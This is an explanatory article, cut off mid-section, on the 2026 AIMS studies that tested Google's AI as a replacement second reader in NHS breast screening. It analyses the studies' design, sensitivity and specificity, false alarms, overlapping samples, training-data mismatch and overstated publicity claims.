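# The Google, NHS and Imperial College study of AI in breast cancer screening (March 2026)

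## How the NHS reads mammograms and what the studies tested

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Many countries regularly offer mammograms to women without symptoms to find breast cancers while they are small. In the UK, two trained people assess every screening mammogram, a practice called double reading. On 10 March 2026, researchers from Google, Imperial College London and several National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts published two linked papers in *Nature Cancer* on whether Google's AI system could replace the second reader.

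In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 115,973 past screens, where it flagged more cancers than the first human reader had. They then tested it live in London without letting it affect anyone's care. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had NHS staff settle the cases that the system and a human reader would have sent for further review, and the outcome was about the same as with two human readers. The interpretation of both results depends on details of NHS practice, some of which vary between screening services.

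### From invitation to diagnosis

Women in England get their first screening invitation between the ages of 50 and 53 and a new one every three years until they turn 71, according to the NHS leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening*. A mammographer normally takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, and the results should arrive within two weeks. About 96 women in 100 need nothing further until their next invitation. The clinic recalls the other four for more tests: a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan, and sometimes a biopsy, in which the clinic takes a small sample of tissue. One of the four is found to have cancer.

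So three in four recalled women wait for and undergo further tests without having the disease. Readers who recall more women will find some extra cancers but also alarm more healthy women, and much of the argument about the AI concerns how it balances the two. According to the leaflet, the main risk of screening is finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. Doctors cannot always tell which cancers those are, so they offer treatment anyway. Detecting more cancers can therefore also mean treating more women unnecessarily.

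According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women aged 45 and over in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. Two readers assess each woman's mammograms, which makes more than four million readings a year.

### Two readers and two arbitration rules

Some readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical imaging. Others are breast clinicians or radiographers with extra training. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives the minimum workload as 5,000 mammograms a year for each reader. If both readers clear a woman, she is not recalled. If they disagree, her case goes to arbitration, a further review to decide whether to recall her. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that Cooper and colleagues drew on, 13 used a third reader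 for arbitration and 33 used a group of two or more.

Some services send only disagreements between readers to arbitration, so a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to the clinic. Others arbitrate every proposed recall, including the agreed ones, to keep the number of recalls down. Among the five services in Kelly and colleagues' sample, the three that arbitrated only disagreements sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the two that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

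When the AI is the second reader, the arbitration rule determines how much human checking happens before a recall. If a service arbitrates only disagreements, a woman flagged by both the first reader and the AI is recalled after one person has looked at her images. If it also arbitrates cases where both recommend recall, people review her images again first. When the first reader and the AI both clear a woman, only one person has read her images under either rule, compared with two today.

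The second reader can sometimes see what the first reader decided. NHS software has a "blind" setting that hides the first decision, but services need not use it. Cooper and colleagues analysed data on 1.1 million women at 43 centres and found that the second reader worked blind for only 34% of them. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first ever screen, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not. So seeing a recall decision makes the second reader more likely to recall, while seeing an all-clear seems to have little effect. At a service that arbitrates only disagreements, each extra agreement to recall means another woman goes to the clinic without further review.

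It is less certain whether this harms anyone. Cooper and colleagues found that centres with blinded second readers recalled fewer women after arbitration, with no clear difference in cancers detected. But first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier opinion to influence them, so part of the difference must come from the centres themselves. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where the second reader starts blind but may choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The records did not show who had looked or when, and the study found no link between reader agreement and the cancer detection rate.

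At four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the second opinion was not fully independent. The researchers therefore compared the AI mainly with the first reader, as the fairest stand-in for one typical human working alone.

### Four measures and one invented example

In an illustrative group of 1,000 women at one round of screening, the visit leads to 8 cancer diagnoses. The first reader had flagged 50 of the women for recall, including 7 of the 8 with cancer.

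*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, here 7 of 8. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. The reader flagged 43 of these 992 women and cleared the other 949, or 95.7%. The *recall rate* is the share of all women flagged, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. For a single reader this is only a proposed recall, since arbitration may overturn it. The *cancer detection rate* is the number of cancers flagged per 1,000 women screened, here 7.

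After 39 months, another 10 of the 1,000 women have been diagnosed with cancer. Three had an *interval cancer*, which is found after a clear screen and before the next is due, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Seven had a *next-round cancer*, which was found at the following screening visit about three years later. Suppose one of these ten women was among the 43 apparent false alarms. The first reader had wanted to recall her, but she was not recalled after arbitration. That flag now counts as correct, so the reader's scores change even though the 50 flags are the same.

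| Measure | Cancers found through the visit | All cancers within 39 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Specificity | 949 of 992 (95.7%) | 940 of 982 (95.7%) |
| Recall rate | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Cancer detection rate | 7 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000 |

The example follows the real proportions fairly closely. Kelly and colleagues analysed the records of 115,973 women, who had 2,001 cancers: 876 screen-detected (found as a result of the visit), 336 interval and 789 next-round. Someone who flagged every screen-detected cancer and none of the later ones would have a sensitivity of 43.8%. In the smaller data set that Warren and colleagues used, 352 of 723 cancers were screen-detected, so the same performance would give 48.7%. Warren and colleagues therefore tell readers to expect a sensitivity of around 50%, even though that looks low. The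 39 months are the three-year gap between screens plus three months for late appointments.

The detection rates in the main comparison also use the long count. First readers had a sensitivity of 43.7%, which for 2,001 cancers gives about 874 detected, or 7.54 per 1,000 women. This matches the rate that Kelly and colleagues give. The figure can therefore count a cancer as detected even if it was not diagnosed until two or three years after the first reader flagged the mammogram.

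Counting later cancers lowers everyone's scores, but only those cancers could show, in old records, that the AI detected something both human readers missed. A screen-detected cancer is in the records only because an NHS reader flagged it at the time. On those cancers, the two human readers together automatically have a perfect score before arbitration, and an AI can at best match them. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, which sets out what the NHS expects of its screening staff, treats interval cancers as inevitable in any programme but states that their number should be as low as possible.

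Some of the later cancers had not yet formed or did not show on the images, so no reader could detect them all, and nobody knows the highest detection rate possible. A flag in the data set also doesn't show that the cancer would have been found early, because if the NHS had recalled the woman at the time, the clinic might have found nothing.

Most women in the studies counted as free of cancer only if a later screen was also clear. In the published papers, that screen could take place from 24 months onwards, whereas the trial's registration had set a minimum of 31 months. Women aged 68 and over, who would soon pass the age limit for invitations, could count as free of cancer without a later clear result.

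In both papers, the AI was *non-inferior* if the statistics could rule out its being more than five percentage points worse than the human comparator, a margin set in advance. This margin is reasonable for sensitivity but loose for specificity, because nearly all the women screened are healthy. In the invented example, a five-point drop in specificity would flag 49 more healthy women, roughly doubling the 50 flags. Kelly and colleagues call the margin stringent by the standards of earlier breast screening research. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this size could have used a tighter margin for specificity, and they suggest separate margins in future. Later sections give the actual recall rates, which are more informative than the word "non-inferior".

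None of these measures includes deaths. According to NHS guidance, the programme uses cancer detection as a surrogate for mortality because data on deaths are not available in real time.

### The shortage of radiologists

The main argument for trying an AI reader is the shortage of radiologists. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, and without action the shortfall will reach 40% by 2030. Older figures appear in the AIMS paper by Warren and colleagues (30%, rising to 40% by 2028) and in Imperial's announcement (29%, rising to 39% by 2029). The forecast date for a shortfall of about 40% has thus moved from 2028 to 2030, though the College cautions that changes in its method make it hard to compare one year with another.

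These numbers describe radiology as a whole. The census gives no separate shortfall figure for breast screening, does not count the radiographers who read mammograms, and measures rising demand by complex scans such as CT and MRI. It lists breast radiology among the specialties with high forecast retirements, at 22%, but the five-year figure for all consultants is nearly the same, at 21%. Differences between regions are larger. London, where two of the three parts of the research took place, has a shortfall of 22%, the lowest in England, and the North East has a shortfall of 43%.

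Software will not necessarily close the gap. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI. Over half use it to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those departments report no effect on their workload. Most of that software assists a human reader, while the software on trial here replaces one. Replacing a reader removes a human reading, though arbitration adds some readings back.

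### The AIMS programme

Both papers come from one research programme, Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS). Its entry in ISRCTN, the UK's register of clinical studies, is titled *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022) and names Imperial College London as sponsor and the Imperial surgeon Ara Darzi as principal investigator. It lists the funder as the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), through which the government funds health research. Imperial's project page, *AI in Mammography Screening (AIMS)*, lists the partners as Google Health, the Imperial College Healthcare and St George's hospital trusts, and the Royal Surrey trust, home of the OPTIMAM image database that supplied the old mammograms. The grant was an NHS AI in Health and Care Award, which NHS bodies ran jointly with the NIHR.

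Public money paid for the evaluation, and Google, whose product was being evaluated, took part in it. Christopher Kelly, the first author of the larger paper, works at Google Research, and Susan Thomas, a clinical director at Google, is an author of both papers. Lucy Warren, who led the reader study, works at the Royal Surrey. Such collaboration is common in medical AI, and the team fixed its main measures and its five-point margin beforehand. However, the registration dates from 6 June 2022, eleven weeks after the enrolment start date listed in the same entry.

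Three parts of the research produced data on the AI. Part A used past records. The team randomly selected 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five screening services (Cornwall, Leicester and Rutland, Oxford, South West London and West of London). Most of the women had been screened in 2015 and 2016. The team ran the AI on their mammograms and compared its results with the human readers' decisions and with what happened to the women afterwards. After exclusions, 115,973 of the 125,000 women remained.

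Part B, the reader study, covered 50,000 women from two London centres, one that arbitrated only disagreements and one that arbitrated every proposed recall. The researchers worked out which cases would have gone to arbitration with the two original readers, and which would have gone with the first reader and the AI. Then 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases afresh.

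In Part C the AI ran live at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024 and processed 9,266 women's mammograms within minutes of the visit. The clinical staff never saw its output. Kelly and colleagues report Parts A and C together, and Warren and colleagues report Part B. The Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS)* also lists a Part D, a series of workshops with members of the public. The AI did not change what happened to patients in any of the parts. Using it in patients' care is left to EDITH, the prospective NHS trial.

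### Were there 175,000 women?

In Imperial College London's announcement of the papers, Dara O'Hare described the research as the largest NHS study to date of AI in breast screening, with 175,000 women. That total adds the 125,000 women in Part A to the 50,000 in Part B and leaves out the live test. It also very probably counts 50,000 women twice, because the two centres in Part B, the reader study, look like services 1 and 2 in Part A.

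| | Service 1, Part A | Centre 1, Part B | Service 2, Part A | Centre 2, Part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women drawn | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Women after exclusions | 23,023 | 23,019 | 22,630 | 22,583 |
| All cancers | 349 | 349 | 382 | 374 |
| Screen-detected | 169 | 169 | 191 | 183 |
| Interval | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Next-round | 112 | 112 | 123 | 123 |
| Cases for arbitration | Disagreements | Disagreements | All proposed recalls | All proposed recalls |

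Every cancer count is identical in the first pair, and the second pair differs by eight screen-detected cancers. The reader study has 51 fewer women than services 1 and 2 combined. Warren and colleagues excluded 44 women for missing or conflicting clinical information, which would account for most of the difference. The X-ray machines also match, with all or nearly all made by Hologic in the first pair, and 88% by Hologic and 10% by Siemens in the second. The locations are consistent with this too. Both centres in the reader study are in London, and only two of the five services in Part A are there. Kelly and colleagues identify services 1 and 2 as the ones that later hosted the London live test.

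All of this is inferred from published tables, but the registration supports it. Both papers have the same registration number, and the ISRCTN entry lists the Part B data as "Same dataset as defined in Part A". If so, the old records cover 125,000 different women. The live test brings the total to up to about 134,000, depending on how many of the Londoners screened in 2016 were screened again in 2023.

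Giving arbitrators the AI's verdicts from Part A is a sensible way to find out which ones human reviewers uphold, so the overlap is not a design flaw. But the reader study is a second stage of work on the same mammograms and AI readings, and its women make up two-fifths of those in the larger study. Where the two papers agree about how the AI performs before arbitration, the agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

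## How Google's system reads a mammogram

The AIMS studies tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system. The system takes the four X-ray images from an ordinary screening visit and recommends either recall or no recall. If it recommends recall, it draws boxes around the areas that led to that recommendation.

### From four images to one decision

The system has three parts, which Warren and colleagues call the global, detection and hybrid models. All three are convolutional neural networks, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Such networks learn from labelled examples to pick out small visual patterns, such as edges and specks, and combine them into larger ones.

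The *global model* processes the four images, two angles of each breast, together and produces one prediction for the woman. It could in principle use information that no single image contains, such as a dense patch in the left breast with no counterpart in the right. The *detection model* processes each image separately and draws a box around each possible lesion, an area of tissue that may be abnormal. The *hybrid model* then scores each box, using the boxes and the last layer of the global model, a set of numbers that summarises all four images. A box's score therefore depends on the whole examination as well as the tissue inside the box.

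The highest box score becomes the woman's score, and the AI recommends recall if it is above the threshold. Suppose the hybrid model gives three boxes scores of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.72 (invented figures), so the woman's score is 0.72. With a threshold of 0.60, the AI recommends recall and displays only the 0.72 box. With a threshold of 0.80, it does not recommend recall and displays no boxes. Because only the highest score counts, several mildly suspicious areas do not add up to a recall recommendation.

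The scores rank women by how suspicious their mammograms look, and the threshold sets the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues report that the model was not perfectly calibrated to give a probability of disease, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72 in 100 women with that score have cancer.

### What the readers see

Arbitrators get a copy of the mammogram with the boxes drawn on it. They do not see the scores for the boxes or for the woman, so they cannot tell whether a box passed the threshold barely or easily. The AI also does not give a reason for marking an area or indicate whether it is a lump or a cluster of calcium specks, although the NHS's screening software requires a reason for each recall. Warren and colleagues suggest that future versions could show a confidence value for each box and the type of abnormality.

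The AI draws no boxes on most women's images. In the reader study, 93.0% of women without cancer had none. Among women with screen-detected cancers, 94.3% had at least one box and most had two, which is expected when the same lesion appears in both views of a breast. The AI drew 0.12 false boxes per woman, or about one for every eight women. Older detection software drew 1.59 false marks per woman in a 2005 NHS study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, which gave readers good reason to start ignoring the marks.

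### The training images

Google trained the system on data from 76,142 women, 63,918 of them (84%) in the UK and 12,224 in the United States. The high British share suits a system meant for the NHS. The mix of X-ray machines in the data is less suitable because it differs from the mix the NHS programme was using in early 2025, according to figures for both from Warren and colleagues.

| Manufacturer | Share of training data | Share of NHS screening machines |
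|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 88.7% | 52% |
| GE | 9.6% | 31% |
| Siemens | 0.9% | 16% |
| Philips | 0.8% | none listed |
| Fuji | none listed | 1% |

Manufacturers process the raw X-ray signal differently, so the same breast can look different on two machines, and a network trained almost entirely on images from one make may do worse on another. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which one manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI's performance. When they discuss the AI's weaker results on Siemens images, they also mention that very few of its training images came from Siemens machines.

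Kelly and colleagues describe the training data as deliberately broad, covering different countries, screening sites, manufacturers and ways of taking the images. They compared it with national screening statistics and, where possible, added data or rebalanced the sampling to cover underrepresented groups. They evidently did not match the data to the NHS's machines. They say future versions should have a larger training pool and minimum numbers for each protected group.

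Some of the training images came from a service that later took part in the tests. At the second centre in the reader study, the random sample included women whose mammograms Google had used for training. The researchers replaced them with other women of similar age and screening history, so the AI was not tested on images it had learned from. But the replacements attended the same centre, so the results there are weaker evidence of how the AI would perform at a hospital whose images it had not trained on.

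### Women the system cannot assess

The system can process a case only if it has exactly one image of each of the four standard views, with none missing and no extras. It also excludes women with breast implants, images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and technical recalls, where the first reader has asked for new images because the originals were not good enough. It handles only two-dimensional mammograms, not the three-dimensional kind common in the United States.

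In the reader study these rules excluded 4,354 of 50,000 women, or 8.7%. Their mammograms would still need two human readers, so a service that adopted the AI would have to run both workflows side by side. The excluded women did not differ significantly from the others in age, ethnicity, deprivation or the make of machine used. The live test excluded a larger share, 1,612 of 10,878 cases (15%), though some for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as belonging to the separate programme for women at high risk.

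A more important limitation is that the system does not use earlier mammograms. A human reader can compare the new images with those from three years before to see whether a suspicious patch is new or has grown. Of the 115,973 women whose data Kelly and colleagues analysed, 99,869 (86%) had been screened before, so the human readers could have had earlier images that the AI lacked. The NHS's targets reflect how much this comparison helps, as they allow services to refer 2.3 times as many women after a first screen as after later ones.

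### Choosing the threshold

Google adjusts the system to each screening service by changing the threshold, without changing the networks. It chose each threshold using past cases from women who were not in the test data, with 10,000 cases for each of the two London centres in the reader study. The studies therefore measured how the AI performs after local adjustment, which Google said it would also carry out before clinical use at any NHS service.

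The research team agreed in advance on the rules for choosing a threshold. They aimed for the highest sensitivity that kept false alarms and arbitration at a level the service could tolerate. The hypothetical group of 1,000 women from the previous section, 18 of whom are diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, can illustrate the trade-off, again with invented scores and counts.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged (of 18) | Healthy women flagged (of 982) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
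|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 27 | 44% | 97.3% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 55 | 56% | 94.4% |
| 0.40 | 12 | 130 | 67% | 86.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 catches two more cancers and flags 28 more healthy women. Lowering it again to 0.40 catches another two cancers but flags 75 more healthy women. Obvious cancers score high enough to pass any reasonable threshold. Faint ones score much like healthy tissue, so catching each additional cancer produces more false alarms than the last.

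Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found is a value judgement. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their rules put sensitivity first, which led to more recalls. A later analysis of the same data suggested that a threshold matched to the human readers' specificity would have reduced false alarms and still found a competitive number of cancers. Kelly and colleagues leave open which approach is better. Under Warren and colleagues' plan, the staff of each screening service would have to agree to the threshold before the AI went live.

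The team set two limits for the live test. The AI's recall rate could exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, and arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. Thresholds can also go out of date. With those chosen from 2016 mammograms, the AI flagged so many women in 2023 that the team had to change the thresholds partway through.

### The 2020 paper and the dispute over its code

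*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, published in *Nature* by McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues on 1 January 2020, made the system's first version widely known. That version also combined three models, one each for the lesion, the breast and the whole case, but it averaged their scores, whereas version 1.2 takes the highest box score. The researchers tested it on mammograms from almost 26,000 women at three NHS hospital groups and just over 3,000 at Northwestern University in Chicago, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study*.

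In the American data, the AI's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the original readers', and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower. In the UK data, the reductions compared with first readers were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The team also had six radiologists read a set of American cases, and the AI's area under the curve was 11.5 points higher than their average. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it.

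McKinney and colleagues also estimated that the AI could cut the second reader's workload by 88%. In their simulation, the first reader's decision stood whenever the AI agreed with it, and a human second reader was needed only when they disagreed. The first reader still read every mammogram, so the reduction across both readers was about 44%, not counting any change in the time spent on arbitration.

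In October 2020, *Nature* published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected that nobody outside Google could check the results. They pointed out that Google's paper came without the computer code and left out settings needed to retrain the models, such as the learning rate (how far a network adjusts itself after each batch of examples). They did not claim that the results were wrong, but argued that the paper had much less scientific value without the code. They accepted that patient data can be hard to share, but saw no such obstacle to sharing code.

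McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue and published an addendum with more of the missing settings. They argued that much of the unreleased code only ran the training on Google's own computers and would be of little use to others. They also thought it risky to release medical software without restrictions while questions of regulation and liability remained open. Researchers could apply for the British images through the OPTIMAM database, but Google did not have the right to share the American images.

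The addendum dealt with part of the complaint by listing settings, but it did not provide a working system that others could run on their own patients. The 2026 papers report tests of a newer version on many more women at more hospitals, which is better evidence that the performance holds up. That evidence probably matters more than the code to a health service deciding whether to use the AI, but it does not allow independent researchers to rebuild the model or find out why it fails on a particular image.

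### An experimental system with a commercial licence

Google licensed its mammography AI in November 2022 to iCAD, a New Hampshire company that sells breast-imaging software. A year later the companies extended the deal from five years to 20. According to MedTech Dive, the new terms could allow iCAD's product to act as a second reader once regulators had cleared it. iCAD was preparing an application in the European Union, and its chief executive, Dana Brown, said the technology might be available in some countries in 2024.

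That date soon slipped. In its *Form 10-K* (2024), an annual report to American investors, iCAD expected to release its first product with Google's AI "in the next 1-2 years". iCAD's own cancer detection software, a separate system, was already cleared in the United States, Europe and Canada. The company planned to use Google's AI mainly outside the United States, where most screening is two-dimensional. It saw room for growth if more countries used AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, which is the use the AIMS studies tested.

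*RadNet's Wholly-Owned Subsidiary, DeepHealth, Completes Acquisition of iCAD* (Axente, 2025) announced on 17 July 2025 that iCAD now belonged to DeepHealth, the software arm of an American chain of imaging centres. It is unclear how the sale affected the Google licence. The DeepLearning.AI article, written after the AIMS papers came out, describes the partnership between Google and iCAD as still seeking regulatory approval, but it does not mention the new owner and may be out of date on this point.

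According to the same article, nobody has yet used the system to diagnose current patients. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, published with the papers in March 2026, calls it "our experimental research AI system". A week later, Xi and Golden (2026) wrote on behalf of Google's research division, in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, that the system's effectiveness in prospective clinical practice remained to be proved. Regulatory clearance alone would not put the AI into routine NHS use, because the screening programme's rules require both readers to be human.

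## The comparison on 115,973 past mammograms

In the largest of the AIMS tests, Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with decisions NHS readers had made years earlier. One advantage of this design is that the human results come from ordinary work, when the readers did not know anyone would compare them with software and their decisions had real consequences for the women.

### How the team built the sample

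The team drew 25,000 women from each of the five services because it expected a group of that size to include about 200 cancers, enough to test the AI at each service separately. Three services had screened enough women in 2016 to fill their groups. The other two screened fewer than 30,000 women a year, so the team also included women screened there in 2015.

A random sample would have had two gaps. Some women had no later mammogram on record, so nobody could confirm that they had been free of cancer. The team replaced these women, except those close to the upper age limit, with others who had a later mammogram, matched for age, screening history and the outcome of the visit. The local databases also lacked some interval cancers. For each service, the team looked up the interval cancer rate in a national system and added randomly chosen interval cancers until the sample reached that rate.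 Where the system had no figure for a service, the target was 3.0 per 1,000 women. Women added for either reason could come from any year between 2011 and 2018.

The study excluded 9,027 of the 125,000 women. Many were excluded under the system's own rules, and others because they were in the separate programme for women at high risk or because their outcome remained unclear. The remaining 115,973 women had 2,001 cancers.

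The main test compared the AI with the first reader, using all the cancers diagnosed within 39 months. The team first tested whether the AI was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with the five-point margin, and only then whether it was better. The statistical analysis allowed for one person reading thousands of mammograms, to limit how much a single unusually cautious or relaxed reader could distort the result.

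### Two more cancers and ten more flags per 1,000 women

The AI had higher sensitivity than the first reader, flagging 54.1% of the cancers compared with 43.7%. It cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader, which met the test for non-inferior specificity. The AI also had higher sensitivity and non-inferior specificity compared with the second reader and with the final NHS decision after any arbitration.

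The final NHS decision had a recall rate of 4.0% and a cancer detection rate of 8.03 per 1,000 women.

| Per 1,000 women screened | First reader | Final NHS decision | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for recall | 55 | 40 | 65 |
| Flagged, with cancer within 39 months | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Flagged, without cancer | 47 | 32 | 56 |

For every 1,000 women, the AI flagged ten more than the first reader did. About two of the ten had cancer and eight or nine did not. In the whole sample that comes to roughly 208 more cancers and about 1,000 more false alarms.

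About one in seven of the women whom the first reader flagged had cancer, and the proportion was slightly higher for the AI, so its extra flags were at least as likely to find cancer as the ones NHS readers already make. But false alarms rose by nearly a fifth, although specificity fell only from 95.2% to 94.3%. Kelly and colleagues note in their discussion that differences that matter to patients can look small when reported as specificity but are clear when reported as false positives.

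The increase in recalls was also too large to be due to chance. The AI's recall rate had a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 5.3% to 5.6% for the first reader.

The AI looks less impressive when compared with the final NHS decision. It flagged 25 more women per 1,000 and found only about one more cancer. But the final decision included a second reader and arbitration, and the AI's flags had neither. In practice, arbitrators would review many of those flags before anyone was recalled. In the reader study, they removed most of the false alarms, along with most of the additional cancers. *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report published on the same day as the study, rightly noted that although the AI found about two more cancers per 1,000 women than one human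 reader, the NHS does not rely on one reader.

False positives went up in the whole sample of 115,973, but in a passage about that sample in Imperial's announcement, O'Hare wrote that the AI "significantly reduced false positives". The trade publication Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) repeated the statement the next day. Google limited the claim to women having their first scan, for whom it is true. Xi and Golden, writing for Google's research division, said that sensitivity improved "without compromising specificity", which is defensible only if a loss within the five-point margin counts as no loss.

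### First screens and later screens

The sample included 16,104 women at their first screen and 99,869 who had been screened before. Of the women at their first screen, the AI flagged 7.1% for recall and the first reader flagged 11.8%. The final NHS decision was to recall 8.5%.

Kelly and colleagues do not give matching percentages for the returning women in their main text, but they say the AI had the highest detection rate and the highest recall rate. Subtracting the first-timers from the totals gives approximate figures.

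| | First screens | Later screens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's recall rate | 11.8% | about 4.5% |
| AI's recall rate | 7.1% | about 6.4% |
| First reader's detection rate per 1,000 | 9.2 | about 7.3 |
| AI's detection rate per 1,000 | 10.0 | about 9.2 |

The human readers were far more cautious with women at their first screening than with returning women, while the AI treated the two groups much alike. This is probably because readers usually have a returning woman's earlier mammograms. Google's system never uses earlier mammograms, so it is not affected when there are none.

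For returning women, the AI flagged about 19 more per 1,000 than the first reader did, and two of those 19 had cancer. By this calculation, false alarms in this group rose by roughly 45%. The overall increase was much smaller because false alarms fell sharply among women being screened for the first time.

The increase in cancers detected at first screens is less certain than the fall in recalls. Kelly and colleagues' abstract and Imperial's announcement both report an 8.8% increase, which is 0.81 per 1,000 women, or about 13 cancers. The confidence interval, −0.03 to 1.64, includes zero, so the AI may have found no more cancers than the first reader in this group. Finding the same number with two-fifths fewer recalls would still be a clear improvement for these women. Kelly and colleagues suggest that AI might help spare women unnecessary recalls at their first screen.

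### Where the extra detections came from

The AI flagged 91.3% of the 876 screen-detected cancers, 25.0% of the 336 interval cancers and 25.1% of the 789 next-round cancers. That is about 800, 84 and 198 women, or 1,082 in total. The first reader flagged about 874. The AI missed about 76 cancers that the NHS had found at the time and flagged 282 that the NHS diagnosed only later.

Kelly and colleagues do not divide the first reader's total in the same way, but figures from Warren and colleagues can be used to estimate the maximum number of interval and next-round cancers it includes. At the two London centres in the reader study, at least one of the two human readers had flagged 15.4% of the interval cancers and 12.8% of the next-round cancers. If the other three services were similar, the first readers in the full sample flagged at most about 153 of these later cancers. At least 129 of the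 AI's 208 extra detections would then be cancers that were found only after the screening visit.

A Danish study found a similar pattern with software from another company, Lunit of Korea. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran the software on 249,402 past screens. They set one of their thresholds so that it flagged the same share of healthy women as the first readers had. At that setting, it found fewer of the 1,475 screen-detected cancers than the first readers (1,156 against 1,252) but more of the 558 interval cancers (117 against 39). Overall sensitivity did not differ significantly (62.6% against 63.5%).

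Kühl and colleagues did not count next-round cancers in their main analysis, and Danish women are screened every two years, so their percentages are not comparable with the British ones. Their result suggests that some of the Google system's lead comes from the decision to accept more recalls, and some from counting cancers found three years later. It also suggests that software and people tend to find different cancers, since in Denmark the AI and the first reader disagreed on 23% of all cancers.

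### The claim about interval cancers

Google announced that the system identified 25% of the interval cancers "previously missed" (84 of the 336 women), and most news reports repeated the figure. Interval cancers tend to have a worse outlook than cancers found by screening, so it would be a major improvement if the NHS could find a quarter of them at the earlier screen.

However, a flag on a woman who later develops cancer can be a coincidence, since the AI also flagged about 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. If the mammograms of the 336 women had contained no sign of their future cancers, the AI would still have flagged about 19 of them at that rate. That leaves about 65 flags, or 19% of the interval cancers, that chance does not explain.

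The positions of the AI's boxes allow a rough check on this estimate. In 88.0% of the flagged interval cancers, the AI marked the breast in which the cancer later appeared. In the other 12%, about ten women, it marked only the wrong breast. A lucky flag should land on the wrong breast about as often as on the correct one, which suggests that about ten more lucky flags landed on the correct breast. The total of about 20 is close to the 19 expected. The number of lucky flags could be higher if women who go on to develop cancer have breasts that are denser or otherwise harder to read, as they may.

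Marking a cancer's exact position is a stricter test than identifying the correct breast. Kelly and colleagues report that the AI marked the lesion in 58.1% of the flagged interval cancers. Only services 1 and 2 had cancer locations drawn on the images, so this percentage is based on a small number of women. If it held at all five services, the AI would have marked the right spot in about 49 of the 336 women, or one in seven.

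The rule for a correct box was lenient. The overlap between the AI's box and the true location had to exceed 10% of the total area they covered, and a breast radiologist checked borderline cases to see whether the box would have led people to the cancer. When the team applied the same kind of test to all types of cancer at these two services, the AI's sensitivity was 55.0%, compared with 61% when any flag on the woman counted. So a minority of its apparently correct flags were for the wrong reason. The human readers' scores may contain similar errors, but nobody can measure them because NHS readers do not normally mark lesions digitally.

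"Previously missed" is also imprecise, because human readers had suspected some of these cancers. At least one reader had flagged about 21 of the 136 interval cancers at the two London centres, but the arbitrators or the clinic had then given the woman the all-clear. The first reader and the AI together flagged 44 before arbitration. For the NHS, the relevant gain is the increase from about 21 to 44, because the AI would replace a second reader who already flags some of these cancers. Most of that gain disappeared when the arbitrators reviewed the cases.

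#### Could anyone have acted on the flags?

Even a box in the right place may not lead to an earlier diagnosis. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examined this in Norway with a different system, Transpara, which had given its highest risk score to 122 of 305 interval cancers. Four breast radiologists reviewed 120 of these alongside the later diagnostic images, so they knew where each cancer had appeared.

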